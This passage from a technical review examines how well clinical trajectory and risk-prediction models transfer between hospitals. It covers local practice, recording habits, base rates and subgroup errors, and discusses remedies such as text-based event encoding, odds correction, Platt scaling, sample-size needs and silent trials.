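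The transfer studies don't show how much this matters. In their 2026 study, Burkhart and colleagues learned the cut-points in Boston and froze them for Chicago and Northwestern, and they acknowledge that this may have affected the hospitals differently. Chicago's own network also used the Boston cut-points, so comparing it with the imported networks can't show how much a poor fit worsens predictions. Measuring that would require scoring a transferred model twice on the same patients, once with the Boston cut-points and once with local ones.

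Researchers have tried other ways of dividing the values, but mostly within one hospital. Lee and colleagues observe that potassium levels of 5.5 and 7.0 probably fall in the same tenth, although the second is far more dangerous. They tested 20, 30 and 100 bands instead of ten, and also bands arranged around the laboratory's normal range. Neither approach consistently improved predictions.

That result is weak evidence about transfer, because bands based on the normal range help least where nothing has shifted. A laboratory whose analyser reads high will often publish a higher normal range, so "just above normal" could mean the same thing at another hospital even if a value of 5.5 doesn't. But the bands would not change the fact that a test order reflects the doctor's suspicion.

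*Curiosity-0826-4B* (2026) describes the newest version of Epic's model, which uses finer bands than its predecessor's ten. The bands at the extremes span the fewest percentiles, which should help with dangerous potassium levels. But the cut-points still come from the results that a particular set of hospitals chose to collect.

There is some direct evidence that what a model learns from test-ordering patterns is specific to the hospital where it was trained. Guo and colleagues gave some of their networks separate tokens for ordering a test, collecting the sample and receiving the result. At the training hospital, this raised AUROC by 0.007 on average and helped in 64 of 74 tasks, but it made no difference on MIMIC-IV, the dataset from Boston. MIMIC-IV doesn't record those stages, so the test shows that the benefit disappears when the information is missing, but can't show whether a different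 ordering routine would make the model's predictions worse.

### Outcomes that depend on local practice

Unlike death, admission to intensive care depends on a decision that hospitals make differently. Suppose hospital A can give high-flow oxygen only in intensive care, while hospital B can also give it on the wards. Falling oxygen levels nearly always lead to a transfer at A but often don't at B, so a model trained at A will rank the wrong patients at B as most likely to be transferred. More accurate measurements or better code translation would not help, because the model has learned A's admission rule rather than B's.

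Burkhart and colleagues' Boston classifiers still predicted death well in Chicago but did little better than chance on later ICU admission. Their explanation is that death is distinct and well documented, whereas transfers and ventilation depend on hospital policy, free beds and, in that period, pandemic triage. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

Pardo, Gómez and colleagues (2026) offer better evidence from four databases in *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework*. They used labelled data from MIMIC-IV to train two recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. One network predicts death in intensive care and the other predicts discharge from it within 48 hours. Neither is a trajectory model, but comparing them isolates the effect of the predicted outcome better than most tests do, because both have the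 same design and use the same 16 inputs, such as blood pressure, creatinine and age. The researchers applied both networks unchanged to eICU, HiRID and a database from Amsterdam, and also trained new networks on each of the three.

| AUROC | Death, Boston network | Death, local network | Discharge, Boston network | Discharge, local network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | 0.834 | 0.950 | 0.552 | 0.716 |
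| HiRID | 0.868 | 0.971 | 0.570 | 0.759 |
| Amsterdam | 0.489 | 0.963 | 0.651 | 0.823 |

The local networks' scores indicate what was achievable with the same inputs. In eICU and HiRID, the Boston network's improvement over guessing was about three-quarters of theirs for death, but only about a quarter for discharge. Discharge is harder to predict everywhere, but that explains only part of the network's low discharge scores. Pardo and colleagues attribute the rest to bed availability, unit policy and national practice, which determine when a patient leaves as much as physiology does.

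Amsterdam doesn't fit this account. The Boston network predicted death there no better than chance, although its discharge predictions transferred better than they did anywhere else. Pardo and colleagues checked the units of measurement and attributed the failure to differences in patients and measurement practices. But they also report that another group's mortality model, also frozen, scored about 0.87 on the same database. Since a model from elsewhere could predict death in Amsterdam, I suspect the problem is more specific to how this network's inputs were prepared.

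The death scores also come from a relatively easy test, because the network uses the last 48 hours of each stay and so compares people about to die with people about to go to a ward. When the researchers moved that window back by a day, the scores of even their locally adapted networks fell from 0.955–0.986 to 0.824–0.906. They didn't repeat this with the unadapted Boston network, so it is unclear how well earlier forecasts of death would transfer.

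Results for individual outcomes in the 2026 study by Burkhart and colleagues further complicate the explanation. For each outcome, the table gives the average score of the study's unadapted LightGBM models at the hospitals where they were trained and across the six possible transfers between hospitals.

| AUROC of LightGBM | At home | At the other two systems | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous dialysis | 0.890 | 0.849 | 0.041 |
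| Death | 0.922 | 0.856 | 0.066 |
| Low blood pressure | 0.794 | 0.703 | 0.091 |
| Drugs to raise blood pressure | 0.830 | 0.736 | 0.094 |
| Mechanical ventilation | 0.853 | 0.743 | 0.110 |
| Very high sodium | 0.836 | 0.724 | 0.112 |

Predictions of ventilation and blood pressure drug use worsened more than predictions of death, as we would expect if differences in local practice were the cause. But predictions of dialysis, which is also a treatment decision, worsened the least. Predictions of low blood pressure and very high sodium, which are measurements of the body rather than treatment decisions, worsened about as much as those of ventilation and blood pressure drug use. The sodium result is based on few cases, since fewer than 1% of patients reached that level after the first day, but low blood pressure was common.

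Predictions of measured outcomes may get worse at another hospital partly because these outcomes also depend on clinical practice. A dangerous sodium level is recorded only if someone tests the patient's blood, and a unit that checks blood pressure every few minutes will catch brief drops that another unit misses. So the type of outcome gives a useful first guess at how well a prediction will transfer, but a hospital should not assume that a prediction will transfer well just because a laboratory value defines the outcome.

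### Habits learned from the record-keepers

Delphi-2M is the clearest example of a model that learned how its data were collected. UK Biobank assembles diagnoses from questionnaires, general practitioners, hospital admissions, and cancer and death registries. Not every source is available for every person or period, and a missing source leaves out a whole set of diagnoses. Shmatko and colleagues found that for diseases recorded only in hospital data, Delphi-2M's predicted rates were on average ten times higher in people whose history already included another hospital record. For septicaemia, a severe bloodstream infection recorded in hospital in 93% of cases, the predicted rate was eight times higher.

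Some of that difference must be real, because people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker. But a ratio of eight could arise with no difference in health. Suppose everyone in a cohort has a 0.8% risk of septicaemia, and the researchers have hospital records for only half of them. The data show the true 0.8% in that half but 0.1% in the other, because other sources record only a few of the cases. If everyone in the first half has some earlier hospital diagnosis, the model can use that diagnosis to distinguish the halves and will learn that it multiplies the risk by eight.

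If the model is then used in a health system with complete hospital records, it gives a person with no hospital diagnosis the 0.1% risk it learned from people whose records were missing. This person has never been admitted, and their actual risk is 0.8%. Ranking also gets worse, because the model puts everyone with an old hospital code, however trivial, above everyone without one.

Shmatko and colleagues also found that diagnoses from the same source influenced each other's predicted rates more strongly than diagnoses from different sources. They think some of these links reflect real clusters of disease and others are artefacts, but they can't tell from their analysis how many are artefacts. Retraining Delphi-2M on a single source and repeating the Danish test would give a better estimate. Delphi-2M ranked people nearly as well in Denmark as in Britain, so the artefacts can't have made its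 ranking there much worse, unless something else about the Danish data compensated. They could have distorted the predicted probabilities much more than the ranking.

Zheng notes that hospitals may record a diagnosis only when billing requires it, so how often it appears in the records depends on who pays. A model trained where insurers reward detailed coding could learn to associate a short list of diagnoses with good health. At a hospital with a fixed budget, the same short list might only mean that staff had no reason to record more.

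A common format doesn't remove such habits. All three systems in the 2026 study by Burkhart and colleagues converted their data to CLIF, but first-day records from Chicago were still nearly twice as long as those from Boston. Sicker patients could explain some of that gap, but the average intensive care patient in Chicago is unlikely to be nearly twice as ill as one in Boston.

### Different patients and different base rates

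Hospitals also differ in how often an outcome occurs. In the test data that Pardo and colleagues used, about 6.5% of the patients in eICU died in intensive care, compared with about 17% in Amsterdam. A difference like this can make a model's predicted probabilities much too high or too low without affecting its AUROC.

Suppose a model classifies patients as high-risk or low-risk, and at both hospitals it classifies 60% of those who die and 10% of those who survive as high-risk.

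| Per 1,000 patients | Source hospital | Target hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 65 | 170 |
| Deaths in the high-risk group | 39 | 102 |
| Survivors in the high-risk group | 93.5 | 83 |
| Actual risk in the high-risk group | 29% | 55% |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The AUROC doesn't depend on how many patients die, but the risk of death that corresponds to a high score does. A model calibrated at the source hospital assigns high-scoring patients at the target hospital a 29% risk, when more than half of them will die. If the target hospital knows its own death rate, it can correct much of this error.

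A different base rate doesn't always make predictions worse. If more patients die at the target hospital because they are older, and the model uses age correctly, its predictions will rise by the right amount without adjustment. The error comes from the part of the difference that the model's inputs don't explain, which may be due to factors such as how ill patients are before they reach the hospital or how good the care is.

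A model can rank patients poorly at a new hospital even when base rates are similar. In the 2025 study by Burkhart and colleagues, about 4.6% of eligible Boston patients and 4.8% of eligible Chicago patients entered intensive care after the first day. For ventilation, the figures were 2.7% and 2.6%. These were the two outcomes on which the Boston classifiers failed in Chicago, so differences in base rates explain almost none of the failure.

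Probabilities can also be badly wrong for reasons other than base rates. *MedJev* (2026) describes a language model that predicts outcomes from hospital records without local labels. Of five such tasks, it ranked patients best on death in hospital, with an AUROC of 0.926, but its calibration error was also largest on that task, at 29 percentage points. The networks in the four-database study were poorly calibrated for death even after retraining on local patients. On the Boston data, the slope and intercept that Pardo and colleagues report imply that patients with a predicted risk of 10% had a real risk of about 1.4%, and those with a predicted risk of 50% had a real risk of about 97%. Base rates can't explain this miscalibration, because the networks had trained on patients from the same hospital.

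A different mix of patients can also change a model's AUROC, even if the model works equally well for each kind of patient. The AUROC will be higher at a hospital that admits both healthy 30-year-olds and frail 85-year-olds than at one that admits only the frail. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) tries to separate this effect from a real failure by scoring the model only on outside patients who resemble those it was developed on, as judged by a generative model. At four hospitals, ordinary validation showed a gap between internal and external performance. Matching patients this way mostly shrank the gap, but a clear gap remained at one hospital, which suggests that the model was less reliable there even for familiar kinds of patients.

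As far as I know, nobody has published a test of this kind on a trajectory model. It would be particularly useful for the ICU results, because nobody yet knows how much of the drop in performance comes from patients whose outcomes are harder to predict.

### Which patients get the worst predictions

Performance may drop more than average for some patients and less for others. The Toronto networks are an extreme case because they were trained on children and tested on adults. Some of them located each event by the patient's age in days. In Toronto, this worked better than time tokens on 71 of 74 tasks, but in Boston the advantage was no longer significant. Guo and colleagues think this is because the networks had to extrapolate. A 54-year-old is nearly 20,000 days old, and a network from a children's hospital has had little training on numbers that large.

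Less visible differences also matter. In UK Biobank, white participants had lower recorded disease rates than others, and rates rose with deprivation. Shmatko and colleagues found that Delphi-2M reproduced both patterns without ethnicity or deprivation among its inputs, so it must have inferred them from diagnoses, sex and habits. The inference is accurate for this cohort, but the same medical history may be a poor guide to deprivation in a country where poorer people see doctors more often or less often than in the UK.

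A group that makes up a small share of patients at the source hospital can also be the majority at the target. In the 2025 study by Burkhart and colleagues, Black patients accounted for 17% of the Boston test stays and 65% of those in Chicago. Suppose a model overestimated risk by 5 percentage points for one group and was right for everyone else. If that group made up 17% of patients, the average error would be 0.85 points, which a hospital could easily overlook. At 65%, it would be 3.25 points, although the model would be no worse for any individual patient.

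Checking whether predictions worsened more for some patients than for others requires results by subgroup at the new hospital. Burkhart and colleagues split their main results by whether a patient's record was unusual according to the network, but not by race. The main results for RAVEN at Stanford and Delphi-2M in Denmark are not split by race or income either, so they can't show whether this happened.

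## What local adaptation repairs, and what use in hospitals has shown

A hospital that imports a trajectory model can adapt it in several ways. The table lists them roughly in order of how much local data they need.

| Remedy | What the new hospital supplies | Zero-shot by task | Zero-shot by site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text descriptions instead of fixed tokens | The names of its codes | Yes | Yes |
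| Base-rate correction | How often the outcome occurs | Yes, loosely | Yes, loosely |
| Platt scaling | Enough patients with known outcomes to fit two numbers | No | No |
| Linear probe or fine-tuning | Enough patients with known outcomes to fit hundreds of weights or more | No | No |
| Continued pretraining | Many complete records, without labels | Yes | No |

Fitting any part of the system to local patients, even just the two parameters of Platt scaling, means its predictions are no longer strictly zero-shot. Base-rate correction is a borderline case because it uses local outcomes, but only as a total that the hospital may already know, without linking outcomes to patient records.

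### Reading the names of events

The Toronto network had no token for about 70% of Boston's events, so it had to skip them. The same group's later model, *PORTER*, released in June 2026, reads an event's name instead of looking up its code.

The model receives each event as a short phrase, such as "Measurement:" followed by the name of the test. BioLORD, a small language model for biomedical terms, converts the phrase into a list of numbers, $h_{\text{text}}$. Phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers, even if they never occurred in the Toronto data. A transformer pretrained on data from 2.1 million Toronto patients then processes the sequence of events.

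Measured values take a separate route. The model rescales a result $v$ by the laboratory's normal range, which runs from $L$ to $U$. A small network turns the rescaled value $r$ into two more lists of numbers, $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which stretch and shift the description:

$$r=\frac{v-L}{U-L},\qquad h=(1+\gamma)\odot h_{\text{text}}+\beta$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying the lists entry by entry. With a normal range of 3.5 to 5.0, potassium levels of 5.5 and 7.0 become 1.33 and 2.33, so the model can distinguish them even if they would have shared a quantile token. There are also no input cut-points to freeze or relearn at a new hospital.

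The method has limitations. PORTER caps $r$ at 3, so if a laboratory's normal range for lactate is 0.5 to 2.0, every result above 5.0 looks the same to the model. When a laboratory gives no normal range, the model uses the logarithm of the raw value, so the same glucose level would look quite different in American and Canadian units. Rescaling also gives the model no information about why a doctor ordered the test.

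At its home hospital, PORTER had an average AUROC of 0.884 over 74 tasks, the same as a fixed-vocabulary network with an identical transformer. The researchers then tested it on the same Toronto admissions and outcomes, but rewrote every event in the hospital's internal terms, replacing the standard names from the OMOP data model. Only two of the nearly 20,000 standard descriptions also appeared among the 524,000 internal ones. They also applied the model to MIMIC-IV, where the patients and hospital differed as well as the names.

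| Mean AUROC | Toronto patients, new names | Boston patients |
|---|---|---|
| PORTER | 0.848 | 0.823 |
| PORTER with random numbers instead of text | 0.780 | 0.812 |
| Fixed-vocabulary network | Could not run | 0.810 |
| Network trained on the new codes | 0.873 | 0.848 |

In the renaming test, PORTER reached 97.1% of the AUROC of a network trained on the new names. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, so it is fairer to compare how far each scored above 0.5, and PORTER's margin was 93% of that network's.

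The random version still scored 0.780, even though it gave each phrase an arbitrary representation, so that a renamed event bore no resemblance to its original. Measured values and the timing of events were unchanged, and a classifier fitted to local labels could use them. Representing the descriptions by their meaning closed 0.068 of the remaining gap of 0.093.

Text descriptions helped much less in Boston. PORTER beat the fixed-vocabulary network on 31 of 36 tasks, but by only 0.013 on average, closing about a third of the gap to a network trained there. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the move from children to adults, which better descriptions can't correct.

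All these scores come from linear probes fitted to labels from the hospital under test, so they are not strictly zero-shot. *PORTER* also discards the part of the network that predicts the next event, which still outputs Toronto's fixed tokens. It does not report a test that keeps this part and runs rollouts. In such a test, the model would read Boston's events as text but forecast in Toronto's tokens, where "top tenth" means the top tenth for Toronto's patients.

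### Whole records as text, in several languages

A hospital can also turn a patient's whole record into text and encode it with a general language model. *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders* found this about as good as Stanford's CLMBR-T-base on the 15 EHRSHOT tasks. In UK Biobank, the text-based method did significantly better on some tasks, which the paper attributes to wider coverage of codes and slightly better generalisation. The encodings still need a classifier trained on labels. In Toronto, PORTER outperformed an encoder of this kind on 69 of 74 tasks, with an average score of 0.884 against 0.863. It also needed 329 times less computing across all the tasks, because it encoded each phrase only once, while the other model re-encoded every patient's record for every task.

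Hur, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-lingual Multi-institutional Electronic Health Record based Predictive Model*, extended the text approach to seven public datasets from the United States, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Austria. They used a language model to translate Dutch and German words into English.

| Mean AUROC over seven datasets | Trained on each dataset separately | Trained on all seven together |
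|---|---|---|
| Best text model, without translation | 0.776 | 0.784 |
| Best text model, with translation | 0.776 | 0.788 |
| 48 variables matched by hand | 0.780 | 0.774 |

Pooling improved the text model's performance and slightly reduced that of the model built on hand-matched variables. But the best pooled score is only 0.008 above the best score from separate training. The main benefit of text here is that nobody has to match thousands of codes between hospitals.

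These are supervised models, and every hospital in the pool supplied labels. When Hur and colleagues moved a model to another dataset, they fine-tuned it on either 10% or all of the labelled data there. With 10%, the text model did about as well as the model that used hand-matched variables. The study therefore doesn't test zero-shot prediction at a new hospital.

### Correcting for a different base rate

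If an outcome is more common at the new hospital, an imported model may give everyone too low a risk. The simplest correction uses odds, the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If the outcome's frequency is $\pi_S$ at the source hospital and $\pi_T$ at the target, a predicted risk $p$ becomes $p'$:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\pi_T/(1-\pi_T)}{\pi_S/(1-\pi_S)}$$

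If the frequency of the outcome rises from 2% to 6%, its odds rise from 0.0204 to 0.0638, a factor of 3.13. A patient with a predicted risk of 10% has odds of 0.111. Multiplying these by 3.13 gives odds of 0.348, or a risk of about 26%. Simply tripling the risk would give 30% for this patient, and an impossible 120% for a patient with a predicted risk of 40%.

The correction is exact if only the outcome's frequency differs between the hospitals, meaning that patients who have the outcome get the same distribution of scores at both, and so do patients who don't. The earlier example of two hospitals with death rates of 6.5% and 17% meets this condition, and the formula converts the source hospital's 29% risk for high-risk patients into the correct 55%.

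The correction can also make good predictions worse. If the outcome is three times as common at the target hospital only because its patients are older, a model that uses age correctly needs no adjustment. The correction would raise an accurate predicted risk of 10% to 26%.

A hospital can guard against this by comparing the average predicted risk with the actual frequency before and after the correction. If the two agree beforehand, the correction is likely to do harm. If they still disagree afterwards, something other than the frequency must have changed. The check doesn't require outcomes for individual patients, but it can miss errors that cancel out between different groups of patients.

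If none of a patient's 100 rollouts includes death, the predicted risk is zero, and multiplying the odds by 3.13 leaves it at zero. To correct such predictions, a hospital would need more rollouts or an estimator such as SCOPE or REACH.

### Fitting probabilities to local patients

Platt scaling corrects the probabilities using local patients whose outcomes are known. It is a logistic regression with a single input, the model's own score $s$:

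$$p'=\sigma(a+b\,s)$$

The constant $a$ moves every prediction up or down, and $b$ spreads them out or pulls them together. If $s$ is the logarithm of the predicted odds, base-rate correction is the special case in which $b=1$ and $a$ is fixed in advance, at $\log 3.13=1.14$ in the example above. Unlike base-rate correction, Platt scaling can also repair predictions that are too extreme.

Gao and colleagues tested this on RAVEN, whose raw scores were unusable as probabilities. They fitted the correction on NYU's validation patients and checked it on the test patients.

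| Average over seven diseases | Before Platt scaling | After |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error, two years | 0.0132 | 0.00085 |
| Expected calibration error, five years | 0.0452 | 0.00318 |
| Brier skill score, two years | −0.152 | 0.0147 |
| Brier skill score, five years | −0.0738 | 0.0379 |

The calibration error fell by more than 90% at both horizons, and AUROC did not change. The Brier skill score compares a model's squared error with the error from giving everyone the average risk, so a score of 0.0147 means the model's error was about 1.5% lower. For rare diseases, well-calibrated predictions can still be of little use for identifying who will fall ill, because a model that gave everyone the average risk would also have almost no calibration error.

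This test used only NYU patients, including 193,236 in the validation set. A small hospital elsewhere would have far fewer. It would also have to repeat the fit for each disease and horizon, since RAVEN's scores were too high for some diseases and too low for others. For a five-year forecast, it would need patients whose records go back at least five years before the fit, with enough follow-up to show who fell ill. Gao and colleagues say that using RAVEN for absolute risks requires recalibration on the target population, so a hospital would have to check and calibrate one model instead of training many.

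Recalibration can't correct a wrong ranking, because Platt scaling keeps patients in the same order as long as $b$ is positive. When the Boston classifier predicted later ICU admission in Chicago, its AUROC was 0.529, so good recalibration would give nearly every patient a risk close to the average of 4.8%. Those predictions would be well calibrated, but staff could not use them to decide whom to watch.

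A single correction for the whole hospital can also move error from one group to another. In the earlier example, where a model overestimates risk by 5 percentage points for 65% of the patients, lowering every prediction by the average error of 3.25 points makes the average correct. But predictions for that 65% are still 1.75 points too high, and predictions for everyone else are now 3.25 points too low. Separate corrections for each group would fix this, but they require enough outcomes in each group.

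To improve the ranking itself, a hospital has to change how the model uses the record, by fitting a new classifier, fine-tuning the network or continuing its pretraining on local records.

### How many local cases a hospital needs

Before paying for any of this, a hospital would want to know whether the imported model ranks its patients as well as it did at home. Suppose a model's AUROC was 0.80 at the source hospital and its true AUROC at the target is 0.75. When patients without the outcome greatly outnumber those with it, the precision of an AUROC $A$ depends almost entirely on the number of cases, $n$. A standard approximation for its standard error is

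$$\text{SE}\approx A\sqrt{\frac{1-A}{(1+A)\,n}}$$

For $A=0.75$, this is $0.283/\sqrt{n}$. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side.

| Cases | 95% interval around 0.75 | Admissions needed if 2% have the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.626–0.874 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 0.671–0.829 | 2,500 |
| 125 | 0.700–0.800 | 6,250 |
| 250 | 0.715–0.785 | 12,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.732–0.768 | 50,000 |

With 125 cases, the confidence interval around a measured AUROC of 0.75 just excludes 0.80. But if the true AUROC has fallen from 0.80 to 0.75, the measured value will be above 0.75 about half the time, and the hospital would then miss the fall. To detect it four times out of five, the hospital needs about 250 cases. Detecting a fall half as large takes roughly four times as many.

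The approximation agrees reasonably well with published intervals. For RAVEN's lupus forecasts at Stanford, which had 20 cases and an AUROC of 0.763, it gives an interval of 0.64 to 0.89, while Gao and colleagues report 0.66 to 0.87. The approximation assumes the source hospital's 0.80 is exact. If that figure comes from a small test, the hospital needs even more cases.

A large hospital might take a few months to reach the 12,500 admissions needed for deaths in hospital, and a small one might take several years. Even a large health system can have too few cases of a rare disease, as NYU did with its 103 cases of pancreatic cancer. Checking each demographic group separately requires 250 cases in every group.

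Checking average calibration takes fewer cases. If 100 patients die, chance alone typically shifts the count by about 10. The hospital could therefore tell that a model's prediction of 150 deaths was too high, but a prediction of 110 would be within the range of chance.

### From stored records to live data

Evaluating a model on stored records can miss problems that appear on a ward. A laboratory result may arrive an hour late, a diagnosis code may not exist yet, and the live feed may name tests differently from the research database. *PORTER* points out that this naming mismatch can arise within a single hospital, because researchers often develop models on data in a common format and then run them on a feed with local names. In the renaming test, which imitates this mismatch, PORTER's AUROC fell by 0.036.

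A silent trial runs a model on live patient data but hides its predictions from staff. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) argues that such a trial can measure delays, missing data and performance at each stage of care, but that measuring any benefit requires a separate comparison.

The paper also proposes checking when alerts arrive. Suppose independent reviewers judge that a patient began to deteriorate between 2:00 and 4:00, and staff recognised it at 7:00. An alert at 1:00 would be a forecast. An alert at 5:00 would not be a forecast but would still give staff two hours' warning, and one at 8:00 would give them no new information. This check would be particularly useful for models that may have learned from doctors' suspicions, as the original Epic Sepsis Model did.

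*STEP* (2026) cites a review that found 75 silent trials of medical AI across 16 countries. One such trial tested EAGLE, a model that predicts a gene mutation from images of tumour tissue. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) reports that EAGLE's AUROC was 0.847 in internal tests and 0.890 in the silent trial. The model typically returned a result in 0.74 hours, compared with 48.78 hours for a rapid laboratory test. But clinicians did not act on the predictions, so the trial could not show whether faster results would improve treatment.

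No silent trial or live deployment of a trajectory model appears to have been published by December 2026. In a review of EHR foundation models, Guo, Arciniegas and Yan found that only 26% of studies tested transfer to an outside dataset and that none described use in clinical care.

Hospitals have run other prediction models with the predictions hidden from clinicians. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes one that forecast length of stay at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. It made and stored predictions for 1,052 admissions over six months in 2024.

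SickKids, the Toronto children's hospital, is running a silent trial of an early-warning model and reports that CHU Sainte-Justine in Montreal is starting one with the same model. Researchers could test a trajectory model the same way, with one silent trial at its home hospital and another at a hospital that supplied no training data. If nobody adapted the model between trials, comparing its live performance at the two hospitals would directly test strict zero-shot transfer.

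### Curiosity and the step to patient care

Epic's Curiosity is the trajectory model closest to routine use. The Yale evaluation, *Post-ED Trajectory Prediction in Abdominal Pain with a Generative Medical Event Model*, tested it on the stored records of 3,000 emergency patients drawn at random from 150,030.

Curiosity predicted return visits ending in admission within 30 days with an AUROC of 0.83 (95% interval 0.79 to 0.87), against 0.70 for XGBoost, a conventional gradient boosting model. Its AUPRC was 0.37, compared with 0.13 for XGBoost and a base rate of 4.1%. This advantage is large, and the sample's roughly 123 cases make the comparison fairly precise.

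Its forecasts of the whole course of care improved less. The researchers sorted the possible courses into 36 classes, and Curiosity's most likely class was correct for 45.9% of patients, against 41.0% for XGBoost. The median calibration error across 45 transitions between stages of care was 1.3 percentage points. This is encouraging, but half the transitions had larger errors, and the result is pooled across Cosmos.

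To show whether patients benefit, a study has to let staff act on the predictions. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) reports on a study of Epic's Deterioration Index, a risk score that is not a trajectory model. RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey combined the score with automatic alerts to rapid response teams, and the study found an 18% reduction in mortality. That figure reflects the score and the response together, so a more accurate model might add little if the benefit came mainly from getting a team to the bedside sooner.

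*EHR2Path* (2025), which presents another trajectory model, says that hospitals would need to validate such models on their own data, including in subgroups, and monitor them for declining performance after deployment. Accuracy becomes harder to measure once staff act on a model's predictions, because a correct prediction can look wrong if treatment prevents the predicted outcome.

Suppose a model correctly gives 1,000 patients a 20% risk of death under usual care. Staff respond to its alerts, and 100 patients die instead of 200. The model now appears to overestimate risk by a factor of two. If the hospital recalibrates it on those patients, the model will then give similar patients a 10% risk. If staff respond less urgently as a result, some patients whom the alerts would have saved could die. To prevent this, *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* recommends that evaluators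 establish that the model did not influence care, or keep a comparison group whose alerts are hidden from staff.
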